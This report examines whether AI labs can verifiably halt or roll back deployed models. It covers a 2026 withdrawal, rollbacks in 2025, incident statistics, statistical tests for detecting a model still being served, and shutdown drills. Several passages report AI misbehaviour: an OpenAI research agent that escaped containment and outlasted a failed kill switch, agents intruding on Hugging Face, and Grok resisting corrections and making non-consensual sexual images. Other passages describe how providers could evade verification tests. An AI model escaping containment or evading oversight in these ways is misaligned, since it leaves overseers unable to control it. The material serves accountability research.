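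Willison also could not tell from the error he received whether Anthropic had dismantled the replicas or only blocked access to them at the gateway. No outsider has published an inspection of Anthropic's servers, or of those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sold the model. The public evidence about the partner clouds consists of Amazon's notice that it had received a request, the errors that resellers' customers saw, and Anthropic's own statements.

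US regulators faced a harder version of this problem when they ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete the face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. A 2024 order required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete models derived from its facial-recognition system. Perez points out that both orders relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider can't readily confirm a deletion. Weights are quick to copy, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. A company that lied could be prosecuted for perjury, but that threat is a real deterrent only if someone can discover the lie.

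### Switching the models back on

Anthropic restored the models in stages. An Anthropic delegation met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), and the two sides spent the next two weeks examining Amazon's report. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own products as the first to regain the model, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow "as quickly as possible". GitHub announced that evening that Copilot had it again, in a post reproduced by traeai (2026). The approval of selected organisations suggests a partial solution to the nationality problem, since a lab that can't sort individuals by passport may be able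 to vet a short list of institutions.

Outsiders checked this stage more thoroughly than the halt. By Anthropic's measurements, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. Perez compares the sequence to the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators let fly again only after operators had completed a specified list of repairs and training. No statute required such steps for Fable 5. The government wanted the safeguards verified because they were the reason for its order, but it published no comparable check that the order had worked.

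### Two rollbacks from 2025

Companies roll models back more often than they withdraw them, usually because of quality problems. The two best-known cases are from 2025, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from postmortems, the accounts that companies publish after a failure.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed whatever they proposed, even bad ideas. According to OpenAI's longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation,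 to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users were still waiting.

For most of Tuesday, then, two people could have asked ChatGPT the same question and received answers from different versions of GPT-4o, with no reliable way to tell which version each had used. A rollback is harder to verify than a halt because customers keep getting answers and have to infer the version from the style. The change in instructions on Sunday night made the version even harder to infer, since it altered the model's behaviour without replacing the model.

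*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the software that serves Claude. The model's weights were sound.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request was misrouted once would probably have later requests misrouted too. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own products and Google's cloud by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September.

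The second fault, a configuration error introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the configuration on 2 September. The third came from a change, also on 25 August, to the code that chooses each successive fragment of text. The change exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. Anthropic reversed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but not for Claude Opus 3 until 12 September, after users reported problems that seemed to have the same cause. Neither fault affected the copies of Claude that other cloud companies sold.

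The table compares these cases with the June withdrawal. The third column includes the time it took to notice each problem.

| Case | Trigger | Time to decide | Time to halt or replace | Completeness | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | Over four hours from the phoned demand to the written order; Anthropic complied the same evening | Under five hours from the order, on Anthropic's API | All customers, by Anthropic's account; internal use outside the claim | One developer timed the API; resellers saw errors; no published server inspection |
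| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints about flattery | Three days from full release | About 24 hours | Free users first, then paying users | OpenAI |
| Claude routing fault, 2025 | Complaints about quality | 30 days from onset to the first fix | 14 more days to reach the last cloud | Different dates for different clouds | Anthropic |
| Claude stray characters, 2025 | Corrupted answers | 8 days from onset | No separate figure | Anthropic's own service only | Anthropic |
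| Claude text-selection bug, 2025 | Complaints about quality | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | No separate figure | One model corrected eight days after another | Anthropic |

Deciding took longer than acting in most of these cases. Without an emergency, though, a change can spread slowly across partner clouds. Anthropic persuaded its partners to cut off Fable 5 within hours, but a correction to its routing software took two weeks to reach all of them. Refusing requests is simpler than replacing software while customers are using it, and a federal order makes people act faster. A fast halt is therefore poor evidence that a lab could carry out a rollback as quickly.

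The 2025 faults also show that small samples can mislead. Willison's script used one account and one route, which was enough to time when his access ended. But a tester like him could have gone weeks without seeing a fault that affected 16% of requests at its peak and tended to hit the same users repeatedly. If a halt left a few replicas running behind sticky routing, one tester might get only errors while another still got answers.

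### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, somebody had decided to stop the system. To find out how often that happens, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Its May 2026 snapshot, which predates the Fable 5 withdrawal, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

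The models first removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it would have been feasible to stop it. Perez settled disagreements by applying rules fixed in advance and personally reviewing the hard cases.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A stop counted only if it interrupted the deployment or the harm, so withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count. The 972 include a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, because it resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days. Microsoft's chatbot Tay counts as stopped because the company took it offline within a day, while it was still producing racist messages.

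In the 241 incidents where someone stopped a harmful system, the most common kind of stop was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies accounted for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system were the least common, with 32. Most stops came through institutions, so an outsider who inspects only the technical cutoff would miss most of what has worked.

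Perez also asked why the other 972 systems kept going. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing. Which was missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
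|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that acted with little supervision, the missing element was technology in 30 of 35 cases. These 30 cases provide limited direct evidence about AI agents, since only six involved software agents of the kind that labs now sell, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The whole collection has only two cases of a system attempting to resist being stopped: a driverless Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first corrections.

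### How far to trust the incident counts

The 80% figure is a fairly robust description of the database. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

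Agreement between two models on how to code an incident is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The sample was too small and too weighted toward hard cases to give an error rate for the whole database, but it shows that agreement doesn't prove the coding is correct.

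The finding about missing legal authority is less certain. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and no agreement figure exists for the finer judgement of whether a gap was legal or technical. The size of the legal share also depends on one coding rule, which automatically classified harms from AI-generated content spread through online platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because victims mainly lacked a duty of removal that someone could enforce across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents classified as legal gaps. Without those 249, the legal share falls from 80% to about 67%, which is still a majority. The rule is debatable, since a reader might reasonably think that the technology to stop a deepfake is missing too once it has spread to thousands of accounts.

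A larger problem is that the database was not built to show whether a lab can halt its model. Incidents are added when someone reports a harm or near-harm. If a company halts a model early enough, there may be nothing to report, so the database probably understates how often stops succeed. Most entries also have little to do with frontier labs shutting down their own models. Far more of them involve courts using flawed scoring software or strangers sharing fake videos than failed shutdown commands. The 80% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a lab's attempt to halt a model would fail. It does suggest that when AI does harm, people often lack the authority to stop it or don't use the authority they have, which is a reason to ask a lab who can order a halt before asking how its switch works.

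### Which halts become public

The halts outsiders know most about happened in easier conditions than the ones they have most reason to worry about. During Anthropic's June 2026 halt, its staff, credentials and servers were working normally. Amazon and the other cloud providers had no reason to resist, and stopping had legal support. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and no one has reported that the model interfered. OpenAI's rollback and Anthropic's repairs took place in similarly favourable conditions, with an earlier version or configuration ready to restore.

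A dangerous failure could remove any of these advantages. An attacker might have taken over the control plane, or a cloud partner in another country might ignore the request. Executives would be slower to act if hospitals or banks depended on the model and had no substitute. Nobody may know whose system to stop. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face ended an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing, but neither company had yet traced the agents to their source. These conditions would tend to occur together. For example, an intruder who controlled the servers could interfere with the monitoring that would have prompted a halt and with the staff accounts needed to carry it out.

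The public record is also skewed because companies publish postmortems mainly when customers have already noticed a problem, as they had with GPT-4o and Claude. If a lab tried to stop an internal model and failed for an hour, or halted a customer deployment and later found a forgotten copy, it would often have no duty to tell the public and several reasons not to. Successful halts that nobody noticed also stay private, though for more ordinary reasons. The missing cases could therefore make an outsider's estimate of how reliably labs can halt their models too high or too low, and more press coverage of the same few episodes wouldn't correct it.

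These cases give very little basis for generalising. Even if the Fable 5 withdrawal, the GPT-4o rollback and Anthropic's 2025 repairs were three independent successes, drawn fairly from all the halts and rollbacks that labs attempt, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3), from the formula for clean runs with *n* = 3).

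## Testing from outside whether a model is still being served

Anyone with an account can add to this thin record by querying a model before and after the company says it has stopped serving it. The simplest test, which Willison ran in June, is to request the model by name at regular intervals and record when the requests start returning errors. One genuine answer disproves a company's claim that no customer can reach the model. Each prompt should contain something new, because some gateways store answers and reuse them for similar questions.

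An error is much weaker evidence than an answer, because it shows only that requests using the model's name no longer reach a model from that account, by that route, at that moment.

### Why the model's name is a poor guide

The operator decides which weights a model name points to. In January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from outside and matched it to an entry in Together AI's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A tester who only checked whether requests to the old name still got responses would have wrongly concluded that the old model was still being served.

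A tester could also wrongly conclude that a model has been halted, which is the more serious mistake when verifying a halt. The old name could return an error while the same weights are still served under a new name, perhaps through a reseller. Resellers' labels are often unreliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that sell cheaper access without regional limits, found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check of whether they served the model they advertised.

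Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a hidden instruction told a model that it was Meta's LLaMA. A withdrawn model and its replacement often come from the same family, so a truthful answer might not distinguish them.

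### Comparing answers from before and after

A better test compares answers collected before and after the halt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester needs many answers from each period. Before the halt, the tester sends a fixed list of prompts many times and stores the answers. Afterwards, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings to any endpoint that might still be serving the model, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ.

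Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* are two different answers from before the halt, and *y* and *y′* are two different answers from after it. The function *k* scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. The tester compares only answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues prefer a *k* that lines up two answers and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).

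Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two answers from before the halt match at 20 positions, two from after it match at 24, and one from before and one from after match at 15. The MMD is 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14. If the same model had written all the answers, all three averages would be about 20 and the MMD would be close to zero.

Even if the same model produced both collections, the MMD will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester has to find out how large a value chance could produce. One way is to mix the two collections, divide them at random into two new ones, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The *p-value* is the share of these shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below 5%, the tester concludes that the two collections differ.

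Gao and colleagues tried this on models they ran themselves. They used 25 prompts, each an unfinished passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each version. When they compressed a model's weights or added a hidden watermark to its output, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected the typical change about three times in four. They also compared 13 models with one another. The test had 100% power for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family, such as Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, where it had 76%. Those two are successive versions of one model, and a tester checking for a rollback would usually have to tell such versions apart.

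A tester can generate reference answers from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model at any time, but has to collect a closed model's answers from the company's service while the model is still running. Fable 5 was available for only three days before its withdrawal, so anyone who hadn't collected answers by then had nothing to compare later answers with. Testing a rollback requires two sets of reference answers, one from the version the company is removing and one from the version it says it has restored.

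### When a difference is misleading

Researchers developed these tests to catch companies that serve something other than the model they advertise. When a tester uses them to check a halt, a difference in the answers supports the company's claim instead of undermining it, because it suggests that the old model is gone. Anything that changes the answers without changing the weights, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt, could therefore lead the tester to accept a false claim that the model has been halted.

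Differences of this kind are common. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that served the same open-weight model. They could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in how the companies compressed and ran it.

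Reference answers collected through Anthropic's own API might not match answers from the same model on Amazon's cloud. A tester who compared the two could wrongly conclude that Amazon had stopped serving the model. The safest course is to collect reference answers from every cloud twice before the halt. Comparing the two sets from each cloud shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

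### Looking for the last 1%

The MMD is an average over many answers, so it can miss a small remnant of the old model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into answers from the original. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected it no more often than chance. After an incomplete halt, the old model could be supplying a much smaller share of the answers.

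To detect an old model that still answers a small share of requests, a tester has to judge answers one at a time. Suppose a company has replaced a model, but 1% of requests, chosen at random, still reach the old one. The chance that 300 independent probes all miss the old model is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

This assumes that the tester recognises the old model whenever it answers. Zhang and colleagues allow for a tester who often fails to. If a share *ε* of requests reaches the old model and each of its answers gives it away with probability *q*, the chance that *m* probes all miss it is

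(1 − *εq*)^*m*,

and keeping that chance below *δ* takes about ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*) probes. If the tester recognises only half of the old model's answers, 300 probes miss a 1% remnant about 22% of the time, and getting back to 5% takes about 600.

More probes also mean more false alarms. If one in a thousand of the new model's answers looks like the old model's, 600 probes of a service that no longer runs the old model will produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time. The tester should repeat any test that gives a suspicious result before accusing anyone.

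Zhang and colleagues make models easier to recognise by asking for random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers deviate from randomness in a different way. When a second commercial model secretly answered 5% of requests, it typically took about 64 queries to tell the mixed service from an honest one. At 10%, it took about 32. If the pattern continued down to 1%, it would take about 320. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them closely related, which the researchers set aside as too difficult to tell apart.

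*API-TAIL* (2026) tests closely related models more directly. It runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. It then adjusts for differences that affect every answer, such as an unusual temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), and counts the answers that still look unusual. The table gives its chance of detecting, after 200 requests, another model that answers 10% of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

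| Model answering 10% of requests | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from a different family (DeepSeek) | 100% | 100% |

The previous release is the hardest to detect, and doubling the number of requests to 400 left the result at 0%. An unfinished update or rollback leaves this kind of mixture. The comparison also included versions of the MMD test and of a rank test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank test draws one answer from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answer falls evenly among the others. After the researchers set both tests to tolerate the ordinary variation between honest hosts, neither detected a 10% share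 at all.

API-TAIL also requires the weights of the model that is supposed to be answering. Outsiders have those for Qwen but not for Claude or GPT, so for closed models they have to rely on stored answers.

### Watching for the moment of change

Most of these tests are too expensive or laborious to run every hour, but there are cheaper methods that can at least date a change. Some APIs return *log probabilities* with each answer, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the token it chose and to a few alternatives. They contain far more information than the token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this to build up two batches from different times. They then calculate

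S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where *aᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier batch, *bᵢ* is its average in the later one, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appear. Shuffling the batches gives a p-value, as with the MMD.

Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No company confirmed any of them, and two replied that they could not share details. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

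The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues, which detected Together AI's redirect, needs only the model's text output. It looks for short prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, so that even a slight change to the model alters how often each word appears. Over 23 days it found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints.

Neither method identifies what changed. A new chip or a software update can trigger an alarm as easily as a new model can. But a tester who had monitored an endpoint before a rollback could find out when its behaviour changed, compare that with the company's stated time, and then run a fuller identity test.

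### Dividing the probes by route

The figure of 300 probes also depends on requests reaching the old model at random, but usually some rule decides where a request goes. Suppose the surviving 1% is all the traffic in one cloud region. A tester in London whose requests never go to that region will miss the old model however many probes they send.

Reusing accounts causes a similar problem when routing is sticky, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 fault. If every request from an account goes to the same server, 300 probes from ten accounts amount to only ten independent probes, and the chance of missing a 1% remnant rises from 5% to about 90%.

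The remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the tester takes a separate sample for each combination (stratum) of route, region and account type through which a customer might reach the model. With three routes (say the company's own API and two clouds), four regions and two account types, there are 24 strata. Ruling out a 1% remnant in each at the usual 95% confidence takes 24 × 300 = 7,200 probes, preferably from many different accounts. If the tester instead divided a single sample of 300 in proportion to traffic, a region with 1% of the traffic would receive only three probes, too few to rule out a 1% remnant there.

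Recruiting people with suitable accounts in the right countries would probably be harder than paying for the probes. The API-TAIL audits cost less than 16 cents per 200 requests. At that price, 7,200 probes would cost under $6, although probing a frontier model would cost more.

The tester also has to set a stricter standard for each stratum, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm across 24 clean strata about 71% of the time. When Gao and colleagues tested some endpoints with three sets of prompts, they divided their permitted error rate by three for the same reason.

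Stratifying by route only helps with routes the tester knows about. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check a halt could publish a list of the places where it offered the model.

### Companies that try to evade the test

Testing is much harder if the company is trying to hide the old model. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise likely test questions and use the right model only for those, mix the two models at random, or stop returning log probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which other researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. After a supposed halt, a company could more simply keep serving the old model to a list of approved customers and refuse everyone else.

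Ordinary product decisions can also obstruct testers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter. This ruled out the one-token test there, but not on OpenAI's own API. Nothing indicates that OpenAI did this to hinder monitoring.

Testers can make evasion harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary work and sending them from established customer accounts. A company that treated such requests differently would risk exposure if customers compared results. Outside tests are still better suited to finding a copy that a company has forgotten than one it is hiding. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-based method was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider, and later results on closely related models give little reason to disagree.

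### How outsiders tested Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, outsiders checked whether the social network X had applied an announced restriction on Grok, xAI's chatbot, everywhere. Users had been getting Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared in revealing clothing, and X first limited image editing to paying users. According to TechSpot (2026), that limit applied only to public replies to the chatbot, and free users could still edit images on X's desktop site, by pressing on a picture in X's app, or in Grok's separate app.

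On 14 January X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers, according to the notice quoted in CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok can no longer undress images of real people* (2026). X also promised to block such images where they were illegal. Ofcom, the British regulator, welcomed the announcement, and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok.

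The restriction did have an effect on X itself. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, measured such images there at below 10% by 13–14 January. But the organisation found that people could still get far more explicit images, including full nudity, from Grok's website and separate app. On 19 January it analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Euronews (2026) reported. The New York Times (2026) also found that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website. The newspaper found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but would still produce leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

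Reuters ran the most systematic test of Grok's refusals, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented circumstances that should have prompted a refusal. One reporter described the subject as a shy colleague who would hate to see the picture, and later added that the colleague had been abused as a child, but Grok still produced the images.

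The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round, on 14–16 January, and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, on 27–28 January. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. Reuters couldn't determine whether the company had changed something or the lower figure was due to chance. If Grok's underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten, so the figures are weak evidence of an improvement.

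The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all of which declined every time. This comparison showed that refusing was technically feasible. xAI did not explain the results and repeatedly replied to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies."

X had promised only to restrict the Grok account and Grok within X, so it could fairly argue that nobody disproved its announcement. But many people would have understood the announcement to mean that Grok had stopped making such images. The testers tried several routes to Grok and found that it still made them. Someone who had tested only the public account on X would have reported that the restriction was largely working.

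Grok's image restriction was also easier to test than whether a language model has been halted. An image of a colleague in a bikini immediately shows that the restriction has failed, but text from a withdrawn model may look much like text from its replacement.

### Copies that probes cannot reach

A probe can only test an endpoint that accepts the tester's requests. Customers' queries could not have revealed whether Anthropic's own staff kept using Fable 5 after the withdrawal. The public also cannot test a private endpoint that a lab runs for one corporate or government client, although the client could test it and share the results if its contract allowed.

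Stored weights don't respond to requests, so outsiders cannot tell by probing whether a company has deleted a model or kept it, as Lieu's bill would require. Evidence that nobody is running a stored copy would have to come from inside the company or from the chips themselves.

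## Shutdown drills and how much they prove

Outsiders can test a halt by probing the model only after the lab has decided to carry one out. A *drill*, a planned rehearsal of a halt or rollback, can produce evidence before a real halt is needed, and the lab can let outsiders watch. But a lab that says it regularly rehearses shutdowns could mean anything from a conversation in a meeting room to switching off a live model without warning its staff.

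### Four kinds of drill

In a *tabletop* drill, staff listen to a scenario and each person explains what they would do next. For example, monitoring has flagged the model, the head of security is on a flight, and a cloud partner isn't answering the phone. Nobody touches a computer, so the drill takes a few hours and doesn't affect users. It is good at exposing confusion, such as two managers who each think the other must approve a shutdown. But it tests willingness poorly, because an executive loses no revenue by saying "I would switch it off."

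In a rehearsal on a *test system*, engineers issue the real commands to a small copy of the serving system that has no customers. They can check that the replicas stop and that Kubernetes does not start them again. But the test system probably has its own credentials and no partner clouds, and its inventory is likely to be accurate because somebody built it recently. It is also much smaller, so stopping its twenty servers quickly is only weak evidence that the lab could quickly stop the twenty thousand that serve customers.

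In a *partial halt*, the lab stops the live model in one region, on one cloud or for one group of accounts, using the credentials and software it would use in an emergency. Users may notice little if the router can send their requests elsewhere. A lab that offers a model through 24 combinations of route, region and account type could test them all in 48 weeks by halting one every fortnight. It still wouldn't know whether all its partners can act on the same night, or what happens when the router has nowhere left to send the traffic.

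In an *unannounced full halt*, every user within the agreed scope loses the model at a time the staff on duty did not know in advance. This is the only drill that tests every part of the claim at once. The decision to halt is still easier than in an emergency, because everyone involved will soon learn that the model is coming back.

| Part of the claim | Tabletop | Test system | Partial live halt | Unannounced full halt |
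|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | In discussion only | No | Rarely, since managers approve it beforehand | Yes |
| Technical means | No | On the test system | For the part halted | Yes |
| Time to halt | An estimate | A poor guide | For the part halted | Yes |
| Completeness | Staff can review the inventory | No | For the part halted | As far as the testers search |
| Staying stopped | No | For automatic restarts | For the part halted | If the halt lasts long enough |
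| Safe restoration | In discussion only | The commands | For the part halted | For a healthy model, not one that needs repair |
| Cost to users | None | None | Delays or errors for some | Everyone loses the model for a while |

### What labs have promised to rehearse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, included an early promise to hold drills. It assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to call for "safety drills", with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how the company's response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". How a lab would respond under such pressures is the part of a halt claim that is hardest to prove with documents. The framework put its Preparedness team in charge of managing the drills, but it left the final decision on them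 to the company's leadership, subject to the board, and did not specify that any drill would involve switching off a model.

OpenAI's promise of yearly safety drills lasted sixteen months. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, includes "Deprioritize safety drills" in its list of changes. The company said it was shifting to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. But red-teaming mostly shows whether an attacker can get past the safeguards, so doing it continuously doesn't replace a yearly test of whether staff can withdraw the model after an attacker has. The same document requires rollback procedures for changes to the systems around highly capable models, but doesn't require anyone to practise them.

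OpenAI has not restored the drills in its later documents. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework's section on safety incidents describes a response plan for detecting, investigating and containing them. The section allows for a retrospective after an incident but does not mention rehearsals.

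OpenAI has set itself some time targets that a drill could test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face intrusion, says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of when its monitoring detects worrying activity in its research systems. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

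A real incident tested this arrangement a month later, on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and that the kill switch failed. Drills are meant to find this kind of fault. The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, while the August targets add up to one hour. The comparison is rough because the targets run from when monitoring detects something, and the two and a half hours may have started earlier.

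In November OpenAI announced a new central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the time from the decision to intervene to the end of the model's output at 35 seconds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay can be as long as 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions it has already checked.

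This is more useful than a general promise, since an outsider could test it with a stopwatch. But Control Room stops a research job, so other jobs using the same weights can continue, and it does not cover the models that customers use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says it has separate ways to take those down, but does not report how long they take. OpenAI could easily support the figure with data, because the monitors can pause research jobs by themselves and every pause is a small test on a real system. If the company published a log of 300 independent pauses that all finished within 35 seconds, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1%, at least under ordinary conditions.

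Anthropic also promised to run exercises for incidents and later dropped the promise. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to writing procedures for several kinds of incident, including a severe vulnerability in a deployed model that only restricting access could address. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The same version included something close to a rollback commitment. If a model became too capable for its existing safeguards and Anthropic could not protect it even with interim measures, the company would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one.

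The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains neither promise. The February 2026 version probably removed them, since Anthropic (2026) describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and the notes on later changes do not mention exercises. Anthropic may still hold the exercises. It withdrew Fable 5 less than four months after the rewrite, and the speed of that withdrawal suggests somebody had thought about the procedure.

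But the change matters to outsiders because it removes a commitment that a reviewer could have checked. Both versions of the policy provide for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. Under the old version, the reviewer could have asked for evidence that the exercises took place, though the review didn't cover how well they went.

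Neither company, nor any other frontier lab, appears to have published the date, scope or result of a shutdown drill. So far, the only public evidence about labs' own drills is two promises that have lapsed.

RAND published its advice on loss-of-control incidents in July 2025, three months after OpenAI downgraded its drills. It recommends that developers set out clear procedures for escalating an emergency, hold regular exercises to make sure those procedures work, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. This is a good reason to begin some drills with an ambiguous alert instead of an order to stop, so that they include the hours people spend deciding. RAND's summary of its recommendations does not give a frequency or a pass mark for the exercises, but other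 industries have had to choose both.

### Drills that outsiders already check

American stock exchanges halt all trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%. Since 2022 their rules, such as Rule 7.12 of the New York Stock Exchange, have required designated trading firms to join at least one industry-wide test of this mechanism a year. Each firm then signs a statement that it was able to, or attempted to, receive the messages that halt and resume trading, process related market data, and send orders afterwards as it normally would.

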